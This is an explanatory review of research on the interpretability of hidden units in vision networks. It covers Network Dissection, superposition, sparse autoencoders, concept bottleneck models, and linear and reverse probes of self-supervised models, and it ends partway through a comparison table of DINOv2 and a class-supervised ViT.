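# Does explicit supervision of hidden units make vision networks more interpretable?

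## What hidden units are, and what it means for one to be interpretable

A vision network is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs information about it, such as the name of the object it shows. It computes this answer through several layers of intermediate numbers. The individual channels of those layers are called hidden units, or neurons. Engineers normally train a network on its final answer alone, without specifying what each hidden unit should respond to. Some units still end up responding to things that people have words for, such as lamps, wheels or fur. In explicit supervision of hidden units, or concept supervision, engineers choose a unit and a named concept, then train the unit to respond to that concept. Researchers dispute whether this makes networks easier to understand, partly because they measure interpretability in several ways that do not agree.

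Here, a concept is a visual property with a name: a colour, texture, material, part, object or scene. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the internals of AI systems, defines a concept as any distinct, reusable piece of information, whether or not a human could recognise it. The narrow meaning suits a question about what people can understand, but a unit can also do a specific job that no word describes.

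### A unit that fires on lamps

In a convolutional network, the standard design for images through most of the 2010s, each hidden unit is a small pattern-matcher that the network applies at every position in the picture. At each position the unit produces one number, its activation, which is high where the pattern is present. The grid of these numbers is the unit's activation map. AlexNet, a 2012 network used in much of the early research, has 256 units in its last convolutional layer, each with a 13 by 13 map. If a unit detects lamps and the network is shown a photograph of a bedroom with a lamp on the right, the unit's map is close to zero nearly everywhere, with a cluster of high values over the lampshade. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph and keeping only the highest values gives a rough cut-out of the lamp.

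Most leading vision models now use a different design, the vision transformer. It cuts the image into square patches, often in a 14-by-14 grid, and computes a list of several hundred numbers for each patch. A hidden unit is then one position in that list, and its activation map is the values at that position across all the patches.

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) found six lamp units in a network trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The training data had no labels for lamps. To name the units, the researchers showed paid workers the 60 images that activated each unit most, cropped to the region that activated it. The workers wrote down the common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. In each layer, around 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters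 of their images.

The network also had more object detectors than a network of the same design trained to classify objects. Objects help identify scenes, and a bed, for example, is excellent evidence for a bedroom. The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the best clue to a scene category, but at only 0.54 with how common the object was. Even so, 115 of the 256 units in the top layer did not detect objects.

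### Units with several meanings

Many units are hard to name because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these units polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite the unit as strongly as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common feature that might explain the unit's responses. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) summarizes earlier findings of units with one understandable meaning and many others that respond to unrelated mixtures.

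The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units. For example, suppose a layer has only two units, A and B, and has to represent three concepts. A lamp sets (A, B) to (1, 0), a wheel sets them to (0, 1), and fur sets them to (0.7, 0.7). Unit A looks uninterpretable on its own because it fires on both lamps and fur. But 0.7A + 0.7B is about 1 for fur and 0.7 for a lamp or a wheel, so a threshold between the two values picks out fur. The scheme fails when a lamp and a wheel appear together, because the sum is then 1.4, which is also above the threshold. It is therefore useful only if most concepts are absent from most images.

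A weighted sum of this kind defines a direction in the layer's activity:

$$s = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_Ka_K$$

where $a_k$ is the activation of unit $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. A single unit is the special case with one weight set to 1 and the rest to 0. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested how good that special case is. For each of more than a thousand labelled concepts they trained weights over all the units in a layer, mainly in AlexNet, and compared the result with the best single unit. The combinations did better on average, both at deciding whether an image contained the concept and at marking where it was. For some colours they did up to four times better. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, accuracy at the yes-or-no task levelled off at about 15 units for scenes and by about 50 for most other kinds of concept.

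Directions can also separate the concepts that a single unit mixes together. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) clusters the images that excite a unit and calculates one direction from each cluster. For one polysemantic unit, this produced two directions, each of which responded cleanly to one of the unit's concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for many such directions at once, without a predefined list of concepts. It is a second network whose encoder turns the activations $v$ of a layer in the first network into a list $\phi(v)$, usually several times longer, in which most entries should be zero. Its decoder is trained to rebuild $v$ from the non-zero entries. In the simplest version, training minimises $\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\phi(v)\rVert_1$, where $\hat v$ is the rebuilt version of $v$ and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on non-zero entries.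 Each entry in $\phi(v)$ is called a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) applied SAEs to CLIP, a network that learns from captioned images. It shows a CLIP unit that fires on anything from cellphones to rulers, and an SAE feature that fires on parrots. However, the training formula does not reward features for being understandable to humans. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) trained SAEs in 27 configurations. All of them rebuilt the activations well, but two scores meant to measure how understandable the features were did not correlate with each other.

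### Kinds of training

Training methods vary greatly in how much they specify about concepts. Self-supervision specifies the least, because the task comes from the images themselves and no human labels anything. For instance, a network may be trained to give matching outputs for two crops of one photograph. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces the best-known recent example, states the aim of producing visual features that favour no particular task. According to the model summaries in *M3Ret* (2025), a paper on medical image search, DINOv3 was trained on 1.7 billion images, compared with 142 million for its predecessor, DINOv2.

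Language-supervised models such as CLIP and SigLIP learn to match each image with its caption. The captions name concepts loosely and do not mark where they appear in the image. Language supervision has begun to overlap with self-supervision, and *M3Ret* describes SigLIP 2 as combining caption matching with self-supervised tasks.

Class supervision gives each image one label from a fixed list, such as "school bus". A caption may well mention more concepts than a class label does, so how to rank the two is debatable, though the class label is at least definite. Class supervision, caption supervision and self-supervision all leave the hidden units themselves unlabeled.

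Concept supervision does label them. The full version is the concept bottleneck model, a network that predicts a list of named concepts and then works out its answer from those predictions alone. One way to train it, set out in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), adds up two kinds of error for every image:

$$L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\sum_j L_{\text{concept }j}$$

Each concept $j$ has its own unit. A large $\lambda$ keeps the units close to their concepts, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network.

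Partial concept supervision assigns concepts to some units and leaves the rest free, usually because nobody can list everything the task requires. The model in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) combines supervised and unsupervised concepts, and it outperformed a plain concept bottleneck on bird photographs and driving scenes.

"Partially supervised" can mean that the labels are weak, such as captions, that only some of the units are labelled, or that every concept has its unit but most images lack concept labels. A network trained on weak labels may have no unit with an assigned meaning. Two papers study the third case. In *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), only 10% of the data had concept labels, and concept accuracy averaged 2.44% below the best fully labelled rival. The experiments in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026)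 delete labels at random, keeping 3% in the harshest case. Work of the third kind aims to save annotation effort and has little bearing on what a network's unlabelled units come to represent.

One question is which kinds of training produce interpretable hidden units without labels for those units. Researchers study this by comparing the units that emerge in different networks. A separate question is whether people find a unit trained on a label such as "red wing" easier to interpret than one trained without a label. Answering the first question doesn't answer the second. Scene training produced lamp units because detecting lamps helped with the task. A unit trained on the label "red wing" has to match the label, and it could do so by recognising a species that has red wings, without using the wing at all.

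### Four ways to score a unit

The most common automatic score measures a unit's overlap with labelled concepts, using images in which people have outlined every lamp, wheel and patch of fur. The researcher takes the region where the unit is most active and computes its intersection over union (IoU) with a concept's outlines, which is the area they share divided by the total area that either covers. Network Dissection, the best-known method of this type, counts a unit as a concept detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04, a low threshold (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*).

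A probe is usually a small classifier that tests whether a layer's activations contain particular information, such as whether fur is present. Fong and Vedaldi's trained weights are an example. High accuracy shows that the layer as a whole carries the information, not that any single unit does. If an invertible linear transformation mixed all the units, a linear probe could learn to undo the mixing and do as well as before, even if no unit still meant anything on its own.

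Researchers can also measure interpretability by testing people. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tests whether people can predict a unit's response. Participants study images that excite the unit strongly and images that excite it weakly, then say which of two new images excites it more. Guessing is right 50% of the time. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether people agree on how to describe a feature. Participants describe it in their own words, and a language model scores how close the descriptions are in meaning.

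Imagine a unit that responds to thin round rims, such as those of bicycle wheels, plates and spectacles. After seeing a few examples, people would predict its response to new pictures almost perfectly, but some would name it "wheels" and others "circles" or "glasses". Its overlap score would be low. Suppose its active regions cover 60,000 pixels of the test images, the outlined wheels cover 100,000, and 5,000 pixels belong to both. The IoU is 5,000 / 155,000, or about 0.03, which is too low for the unit to count as a wheel detector. If the list of concepts has no entry for rims, the unit may well not match any other concept either. A probe on the whole layer might still find wheels nearly every time, even if this unit contributes little.

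Real units have the same problem. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports a unit in a scene classifier whose IoU with airplanes is only 0.09. A cut-off on the unit's peak activation still distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, make the opposite complaint about an AlexNet unit that looks like a detector for Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most strongly, 59 show Monarchs. But the test set holds 1,241 Monarchs, so a cut-off at that level misses 95% of them, and 72 do not activate the unit at all. When the cut-off is lowered to the best compromise between catching Monarchs and excluding other images, more than 99% of the images above it show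 something else. That last figure makes the unit look worse than it is, because Monarchs are so rare among the 721,536 images. A unit that fired on every Monarch and just 2% of the other images would still be wrong nine times in ten. The missed Monarchs are the stronger objection, because a person who had seen only the top 60 images would expect the unit to fire on nearly all Monarchs.

Even when people agree on what a unit detects, they may be wrong. Gale and colleagues also showed volunteers artificial images generated to excite each unit, and asked whether the images had an object in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for only 4.3% of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. For those units, the volunteers mostly gave the same name, but it matched the object in the photograph that most excited the unit only about a third of the time. They called one unit "dogs". The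 photograph that most excited it did show a dog, a flat-coated retriever, but the category with the highest average activation was "monitor".

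## Network Dissection: counting concept detectors under different training tasks

Asking people to name units is slow and error-prone. The last layer of a large network can have two thousand units, so comparing many networks this way would take tens of thousands of judgements. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the job by naming each unit after the concept whose outlines in the images overlapped most with the regions where the unit was active. This let them count the nameable units in networks trained on different tasks and see whether human labels affected the count.

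### From activation map to detector

The outlined images make up Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which combines five earlier datasets. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of talk slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, it contains 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. The concepts fall into six categories: 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. The category counts total more than 1,197, presumably because some concepts belong to more than one category.

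Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. Software assigned each pixel one of the eleven colour names. A pixel can carry several labels, so one on a black cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The researchers merged synonyms, dropped 29 words that were too general (such as "machine" for a car) and kept only concepts with at least ten images. The average scene has 38 example images, while the average object has 491.

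To score a unit, the program runs the finished network on every Broden image and records the unit's activation map. It then decides what counts as firing. For each unit $k$ it finds the level $T_k$ that the activation $a_k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, taken over all the images:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Each unit needs its own level because units work on different scales. One may rarely exceed 3 while another often reaches 200.

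The activation map is much coarser than the outlines, so the program enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, which fills each gap with a weighted average of the nearest values. The pixels of image $x$ where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$ make up the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$, the unit's score for that concept is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

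Both sums run over all the images that have any label from the concept's category. A unit's score therefore drops if it fires in images that don't contain the concept, or outside the concept's region in images that do.

Suppose lamps cover 40,000 pixels across the test images and a unit fires on 60,000. If 12,000 pixels are in both sets, the union is 40,000 + 60,000 − 12,000 = 88,000, and the IoU is 12,000 / 88,000, or 0.136. That is above the cut-off of 0.04, so the unit counts as a lamp detector. If the overlap is only 3,000 pixels, the union grows to 97,000 and the IoU falls to 0.031, so the unit does not count.

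If a unit qualifies as a detector for several concepts, Bau and colleagues assign it the one with the highest score. They score a whole layer by counting the different concepts that have at least one detector, and call this count the number of unique detectors. Six lamp detectors add only one to the count.

The term "detector" overstates what some of these units do. In the lamp example, the unit would pass with an overlap of 3,847 pixels, even though about 94% of its active area would then lie outside any lamp. Units with higher scores can still respond to more than one thing. *Network Dissection* shows a unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, that passes as a dog detector with an IoU of 0.152 but fires on horses too. Another scores 0.144 for airplanes and also responds to white ellipsoids. Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off by reporting that changing it altered the number of detectors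 but not the order of the networks.

The 0.5% level also restricts which concepts a unit can match. Every unit's mask covers roughly 0.5% of the total image area. If a concept covers 20% of the area, a unit that fires on nothing else scores at most 0.5 / 20, or 0.025. For a concept that covers 0.01%, the best possible score is 0.01 / 0.5, or 0.02. So a concept needs to cover between 0.02% and 12.5% of the area to have a detector. These limits are approximate, because the sums leave out images with no labels in the relevant category. Common colours are close to the upper limit or beyond it, because all the pixels are divided among only eleven colour names.

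Zhou and colleagues tested other levels in the extended version of the paper. When they let units fire on more of the image, more units matched general concepts such as colours and textures. For example, a unit for paintings and a unit for horses both matched "brown" instead. With a level tighter than 0.5%, the method found fewer objects. The mix of colours, textures and objects found in a network therefore depends partly on this level, though it was the same for every network in the comparison.

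### Class labels against self-supervision

To compare training tasks, Bau and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer, conv5, of AlexNet or close variants of it. Object and part detectors were more common in conv5 than in earlier layers, which mostly had colour and texture detectors.

One network was untrained, with random weights. Four were trained on class labels from ImageNet (1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, mostly objects), from two versions of the scene collection Places, or from ImageNet and Places combined. Another ten were self-supervised. Some learned from still images, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from a photograph or by adding colour to a grey image. Others learned from video or camera movement, for example by tracking objects, putting frames in order, or predicting the sound that accompanies a frame. The extended paper raised the number of self-supervised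 networks to twelve.

The network trained on Places365, the version of Places with 365 scene categories, had the largest number of unique detectors. In the bar chart in *Network Dissection*, the other three class-supervised networks come next, apparently in descending order. The self-supervised networks follow, from tracking down to frame order, and the untrained network is last. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues write that none of the self-supervised tasks came close to ImageNet or Places.

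For object detectors alone, Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give exact counts for two class-supervised designs, AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet:

| Network | Source of class labels | Units that detect an object | Different objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
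| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

AlexNet trained on scene labels had detectors for nearly twice as many different objects as AlexNet trained on object labels. Both networks had class supervision, so the choice of images and labels matters a good deal even when the kind of supervision stays the same.

The two columns give different rankings for ResNet. The ImageNet version has more units that detect an object, but the Places version detects more kinds of object. More than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of dog, and dog detectors are the most common object detectors in the networks trained on it, so many units share one label. Of the 2,048 units in ResNet's last convolutional layer, 42% detect an object in the ImageNet version and 38% in the Places version. The number of unique detectors measures the variety of concepts a layer detects. The share of units that detect a concept is probably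 more useful to someone trying to interpret the units one by one.

The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. *Network Dissection* lists the best match in each of the three strongest categories for four of them:

| Training task | Best matches, with IoU |
|---|---|
| Predicting sound | chequered texture 0.102, car 0.063, head 0.061 |
| Jigsaw puzzles | head 0.091, perforated texture 0.085, sky 0.069 |
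| Colorization | dotted texture 0.140, head 0.056, sky 0.048 |
| Tracking | chequered texture 0.167, grass 0.120, red 0.100 |

The object detectors that did emerge were fairly weak. The slides by Zhou and colleagues show a car unit in the Places-trained AlexNet with an IoU of 0.13, about twice the score of the car unit in the sound network. They also show a tree unit in the colorization network that scored 0.039, just below the cut-off.

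Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent whatever the training task requires. People and cars make noise, so recognising them helps to predict sound. Solving a jigsaw puzzle requires working out how the parts of an object or scene fit together, which may be why the network trained on jigsaws had a head detector. Recognising textures might be enough to colour a lawn or follow something from frame to frame.

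Network Dissection also mentions that the colorization network had almost no colour detectors, even though its task was to predict colour. This is weaker support than it looks, because there is a simpler explanation. The network only takes in grey images, so its units could infer that a patch was likely to be green, but they had no colour to respond to.

The extended paper has better evidence that the training task shapes the units. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Places365. A unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog units became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in scene categories such as pastures and corrals. In the other direction, from Places365 to ImageNet, many units turned into dog detectors, and the number of different objects detected slowly fell. In the move to Places365, that number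 dropped at first and then kept rising. Each network kept the same design and starting weights, so the changes must come from the new labels and images.

Zhou and colleagues also ran an early test of language supervision. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet in the table, to write captions for photographs, using five human-written captions per image. Many object detectors emerged. But this network used a different design and set of images from AlexNet, so the result can't be used to rank captions against class labels or self-supervision.

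A bigger problem with the comparison is that these self-supervised networks were weak in general. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of each network's last convolutional layer to recognise scenes and objects in other datasets. The class-supervised networks did much better, and networks with more object detectors tended to score higher. The self-supervised networks may therefore have had few object detectors because their tasks taught them little about objects, whether or not the lack of human labels was the cause. A smaller problem is that some of the tasks used video frames instead of photographs. Another is that testing every network at conv5 could miss object detectors that a self-supervised network has in an earlier layer.

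The ranking shows that training tasks from roughly 2015 to 2017 produced few object detectors in AlexNet, but it doesn't show that a network needs human labels to develop them. Much stronger methods such as DINOv3 have since replaced those tasks, so the ranking is best read as a historical result.

### Rotating the units

Counting detectors makes sense only if single units are more meaningful than arbitrary combinations of units. When Bau and colleagues did this work, the default view was that they are not. An earlier paper had found random combinations to be just as meaningful. If so, any other set of directions in the layer would give a similar count of interpretable features, and the count would not measure anything specific to the units.

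Bau and colleagues tested whether random directions are as meaningful as the original units, using the AlexNet trained on Places205, the version with 205 scene categories. They multiplied the 256 conv5 activations, $f(x)$, by a random rotation matrix $Q$. This produced 256 new units, each a weighted sum of all the old ones, with a typical weight of about 1/16. They then scored the new units in the usual way. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. If random directions were as meaningful as the original units, the number would have stayed about the same, though for different concepts.

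The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose $Q^{\top}$ undoes it. Let $g$ be the rest of the network, which turns the conv5 activations into an answer, and let $r = Qf(x)$ be the rotated activations. Then

$$g(Q^{\top}r)=g(Q^{\top}Qf(x))=g(f(x))$$

A network that uses the rotated units can therefore give the same answer as the original network on every image. Two networks can be equally accurate, and perform equally well on any linear probe, even if one has five times as many unique detectors as the other.

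With partial rotations, the number of detectors fell as the researchers rotated the layer further. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365. Both lost many of their detectors, and the Places365 network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

Training evidently aligns some concepts with single units, plausibly because AlexNet sets negative activations to zero separately for each unit, which distinguishes the units from other directions in the layer. However, the experiment compares units only with random directions. A carefully chosen direction can still match a concept better than a single unit does, as Fong and Vedaldi's trained combinations of units did.

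The experiment also shows that a unit's top images can be misleading. Zhou and colleagues found a direction in the rotated layer whose top images consistently showed heads, but over the whole dataset it matched heads less well than the best unit in the original layer did.

### Batch normalization and other training choices

Some ordinary training choices also change the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues trained several versions of AlexNet on Places205, changing one thing at a time. Three runs from different random starting weights all reached about 50.0% accuracy and had similar numbers of detectors, so the measure is fairly stable. Removing dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, lowered accuracy to 49.2% and produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

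Batch normalization had a larger effect. This technique rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread within each batch of training images, which speeds up training. It raised accuracy to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of unique detectors. The researchers' explanation is that evening out the units' scales makes it easier for training to rotate the layer, with much the same result as the random rotation above. They call this an intuition and did not test it. (A later method, concept whitening, rotates a layer on purpose so that its units line up with named concepts.)

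Batch normalization does not always leave a network with few detectors. ResNet uses it throughout and still had far more unique detectors than AlexNet, though it also has eight times as many units in its last convolutional layer. The batch normalization finding still complicates the comparison of training tasks, because some of the self-supervised networks had designs derived from AlexNet, and a small difference in design could account for part of the gap.

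Adding units can also raise the score. Zhou and colleagues built an AlexNet with 768 units in conv5 instead of 256 and simplified the layers after it. This network had many more unique detectors, and its accuracy was only about half a percentage point lower. Widening conv5 to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. The researchers acknowledge that their measure may favour large networks, so the AlexNet results allow a fairer comparison of training tasks than the ResNet results.

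In the network trained on Places205, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps. Each step used 256 images, so this was roughly one pass through the dataset. Some units changed what they detected during training, including two that started as road detectors and ended up detecting cars and airplanes.

### Do people accept the labels?

Bau and colleagues paid raters to check the automatic labels. For each unit, the raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and said whether a given word or phrase described most of those regions. The test covered only units that people had already managed to describe, 194 of the 256 in conv5. For these units, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions other people wrote. The accepted automatic labels cover about 138 units, or 54% of the layer.

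The automatic labels did worse in earlier layers. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of them, against 82% of the human descriptions. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden having too few colours and textures to describe most of the simple patterns that these units respond to. Some disagreements were about word choice. The method labelled one unit "chequered" that people called "windows", and another "crosswalk" that people called "horizontal lines". In each case, either label might help someone predict what the unit will respond to.

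The raters saw only the images that activated each unit most, so they could not tell how many examples of the concept a unit misses, as with Gale and colleagues' Monarch unit. The IoU score does count missed examples, across the whole dataset.

The labels can also help explain a network's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise human activities from a network's units. For each prediction, they multiplied each unit's activation by its weight in the classifier and looked at the labels of the units that contributed most. When the classifier mistook a photograph of gardening for "cutting vegetables", one of the units that contributed most was a table unit, which had fired on the ground. This kind of explanation depends on the unit's label being right, which is far from certain with a cut-off of 0.04.

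### What Broden leaves out

Broden has no label for some things that units may respond to, such as the corner of a room, an example from Zhou and colleagues. A unit that responds to the legs of wooden stools would overlap only slightly with "chair", so it might not count as a detector either. The method also tests units one at a time, so it misses any concept that several units represent together. If superposition is common, there could be many such concepts. A low count may therefore mean that a network's units are hard to understand, or that they respond to things Broden doesn't label.

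The list may also favour networks trained on scenes. Broden includes 468 kinds of scene, and the Places networks are trained to recognise scene categories. Broden's objects come largely from the ADE20K dataset. According to Zhou (2018), in *Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence*, the images in ADE20K came from three collections, including Places, and its creators chose them to cover 900 scene categories. Broden's pictures are therefore similar to those the Places networks trained on, and many of its objects are common in rooms and streets. A unit in an ImageNet network that detects one breed of dog would be scored against the general label "dog", which would lower its score. It is unclear how much of the Places networks' lead comes from this.

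The outlines are not fully reliable. A single expert annotated ADE20K. Zhou reports that when this annotator relabelled 61 of the images six months later, only 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. Two outside annotators who labelled 20 images disagreed with the expert on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels. The one who came closer disagreed mainly because they had outlined far fewer objects. Even if a unit fired on every lamp, each lamp the annotator had missed would lower its score. Errors like this lower the scores of all the networks, so they probably affect the ranking less than the choice of concepts does.

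## Probing self-supervised networks for concepts

Self-supervised training improved greatly in the years after Network Dissection. Researchers usually track this with a linear probe. They freeze a finished network, train one linear layer on its output to predict an image's ImageNet class, and report the accuracy. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO, reports 77.0% for a small vision transformer trained without labels. A similar network trained on the class labels reached 79.8%, so labels make little difference on this test. But the probe uses the whole layer, and a layer can represent a concept even if no single unit does.

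### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe for fur can be equally accurate whether it relies almost entirely on one unit or on several hundred. A person could find a single fur unit by looking at the images that activate it, but if the information is spread across hundreds of units, someone who inspects them one by one may never notice that the layer encodes fur.

Colour seems to be spread across many units. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to rebuild photographs from the activations of SigLIP and SigLIP 2. They swapped red and blue in the rebuilt picture by multiplying each patch's 768 activations by a single orthogonal matrix, which mixes the units together. This shows that the layer clearly contains information about colour. But the researchers chose this kind of matrix in advance and did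 not check whether changing a few units would have been enough.

The reconstructed images were more faithful for SigLIP 2, which adds self-supervised tasks and captioning to SigLIP's caption matching, than for SigLIP. This means SigLIP 2's layers keep more detail, but not necessarily that they are easier to interpret, since raw pixels keep all the detail and are not an interpretable representation. A probe therefore has to be simple to be informative, because a powerful enough one could detect fur from the pixels alone.

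### Predicting clusters from concepts

Linear probes also test one concept at a time, so they can miss combinations. For example, a network might sort images into four tight groups: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. If the two red groups sit at opposite corners of a square and the two blue groups at the other corners, no straight line separates red from blue. A linear probe for "red" then fails, even though each group is easy to name.

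Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, addressed this by running the probe in reverse. They passed the ImageNet training images through a network and used K-means to sort the activations into 1,000 clusters. They described each image with many yes-or-no concepts, including its ImageNet class and the objects, scenes, materials and textures that other classifiers had predicted. They then trained a linear model to predict an image's cluster from its concepts. This model can identify red squares by adding a score for "red" to a score for "square".

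The result is a measure of mutual information:

$$I = H(\text{cluster}) - H(\text{cluster}\mid\text{concepts})$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the cluster before looking at the concepts, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With 1,000 equally common clusters, the first term is $\ln 1000$, about 6.9. If the concepts narrow the choice to ten equally likely clusters, the second term is $\ln 10$, about 2.3, so the concepts provide two thirds of the information. The researchers estimate the second term from the linear model's errors on held-out images, a method that can only overstate that term.

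They ranked about twenty self-supervised methods. The table gives some of the scores, normalised so that 100 is a perfect match, next to each network's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network design | Training | Linear probe (%) | Reverse probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v1 | 60.6 | 55.9 |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| ResNet-50 | OBoW | 73.8 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
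| ResNet-50 | Class labels | – | 83.2 |
| ViT-Base | MoCo-v3 | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| ViT-Base | DINO | 78.2 | 81.5 |
| ViT-Base | Class labels | – | 94.4 |

The two probes rank the methods in mostly the same order, though DINO drops behind OBoW and MoCo-v3 among the ResNets. Methods that form clusters during training, such as OBoW, tended to score higher than expected from their linear-probe accuracy. That may be partly because the test is also based on clusters.

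Class-supervised networks have a large lead in both designs, but the test favours them because the concept list includes the 1,000 ImageNet labels, which they were trained to assign to these images. Laina and colleagues also tested four self-supervised networks on Places images, without the ImageNet labels, and the networks ranked in much the same order as before. This test did not include a class-supervised network, so the size of its lead on concepts further from its training labels is unknown.

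More surprisingly, some self-supervised clusters closely follow ImageNet's labels. For MoCo-v3, the labels alone gave a score of 67.7, and adding scenes or materials raised it by 0.3 or less. For the older MoCo-v1, the labels gave only 47.7, and scenes or materials each added 2.9. Describing some clusters still required concepts that ImageNet lacks. For example, two MoCo-v2 clusters contained French horns, and the concept "person" helped tell them apart.

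These results provide little evidence about single units, because k-means groups images by the distance between their activations, and rotating a layer doesn't change those distances. The random rotation that removed most of AlexNet's unique detectors would not change its clusters, so its reverse-probe score would stay the same.

### Can people recognise the clusters?

The reverse probe involved no human test, but Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) had already tested people on similar clusters in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*. Participants saw ten images from a cluster and chose which of two new images fitted better, so guessing would be right half the time. The clusters came from two self-supervised methods, SeLa and MoCo, with 3,000 from each. The researchers grouped the clusters by purity, which is 1 if all the images in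 a cluster share an ImageNet label and lower if the labels are mixed.

When the wrong answer was a random image, people scored at least 93.8% on every group tested except the least pure, where they scored 71.8% for SeLa and 89.8% for MoCo, compared with 99.0% on 20 of ImageNet's own classes. So a cluster can make sense to people even if it doesn't match a label.

The scores fell to between 55% and 75% when the wrong answer came from the most similar cluster. There were three times as many clusters as ImageNet classes, so many neighbouring clusters probably divided one class into arbitrary pieces, though some divisions were meaningful, such as the one between indoor and beach volleyball. The researchers did not run this harder version on ImageNet's classes, where people might also struggle to tell two similar breeds of dog apart after seeing ten photographs.

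In a second test, people saw a written description instead of the ten examples. For clusters outside the least pure group, people using descriptions written by humans were right at least 94% of the time. These are good results for self-supervision, but Laina and colleagues did not test clusters from a class-supervised network, and a cluster can be readable even if no single unit is.

### Single dimensions in DINOv2 and a class-supervised network

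Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, examined units one at a time. They compared DINOv2-Base with a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet's class labels. Both have 12 layers with 768 hidden units each. A vision transformer usually computes one extra list of activations, the CLS token, to summarise the whole image. The researchers took this list from the final layer for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and kept only the sign of each number. They checked how well each unit's sign picked out 12 broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as primates and vehicles.

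Their measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one random image that shows the concept and one that does not. AUC is the probability that the first gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the score is only a sign, this simplifies to

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1+p_+-p_-}{2}$$

where $p_+$ is the share of images with the concept for which the dimension is positive, and $p_-$ is the share of other images for which it is positive. A dimension that is positive for 80% of primates and 16% of everything else scores 0.82.

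| Group | Images | Best dimension: DINOv2 | Best dimension: ViT-Base | Dimensions above 0.70: DINOv2 | Dimensions above 0.70: ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primate | 18 | 0.819 | 0.808 | 30 | 107 |
| Cat | 13 | 0.780 | 0.807 | 26 | 48 |
| Furniture | 12 | 0.749 | 0.729 | 2 | 6 |
| Food | 46 | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicle | 33 | 0.667 | 0.737 | 0 | 3 |
| Dog | 118 | 0.666 | 0.758 | 0 | 8 |

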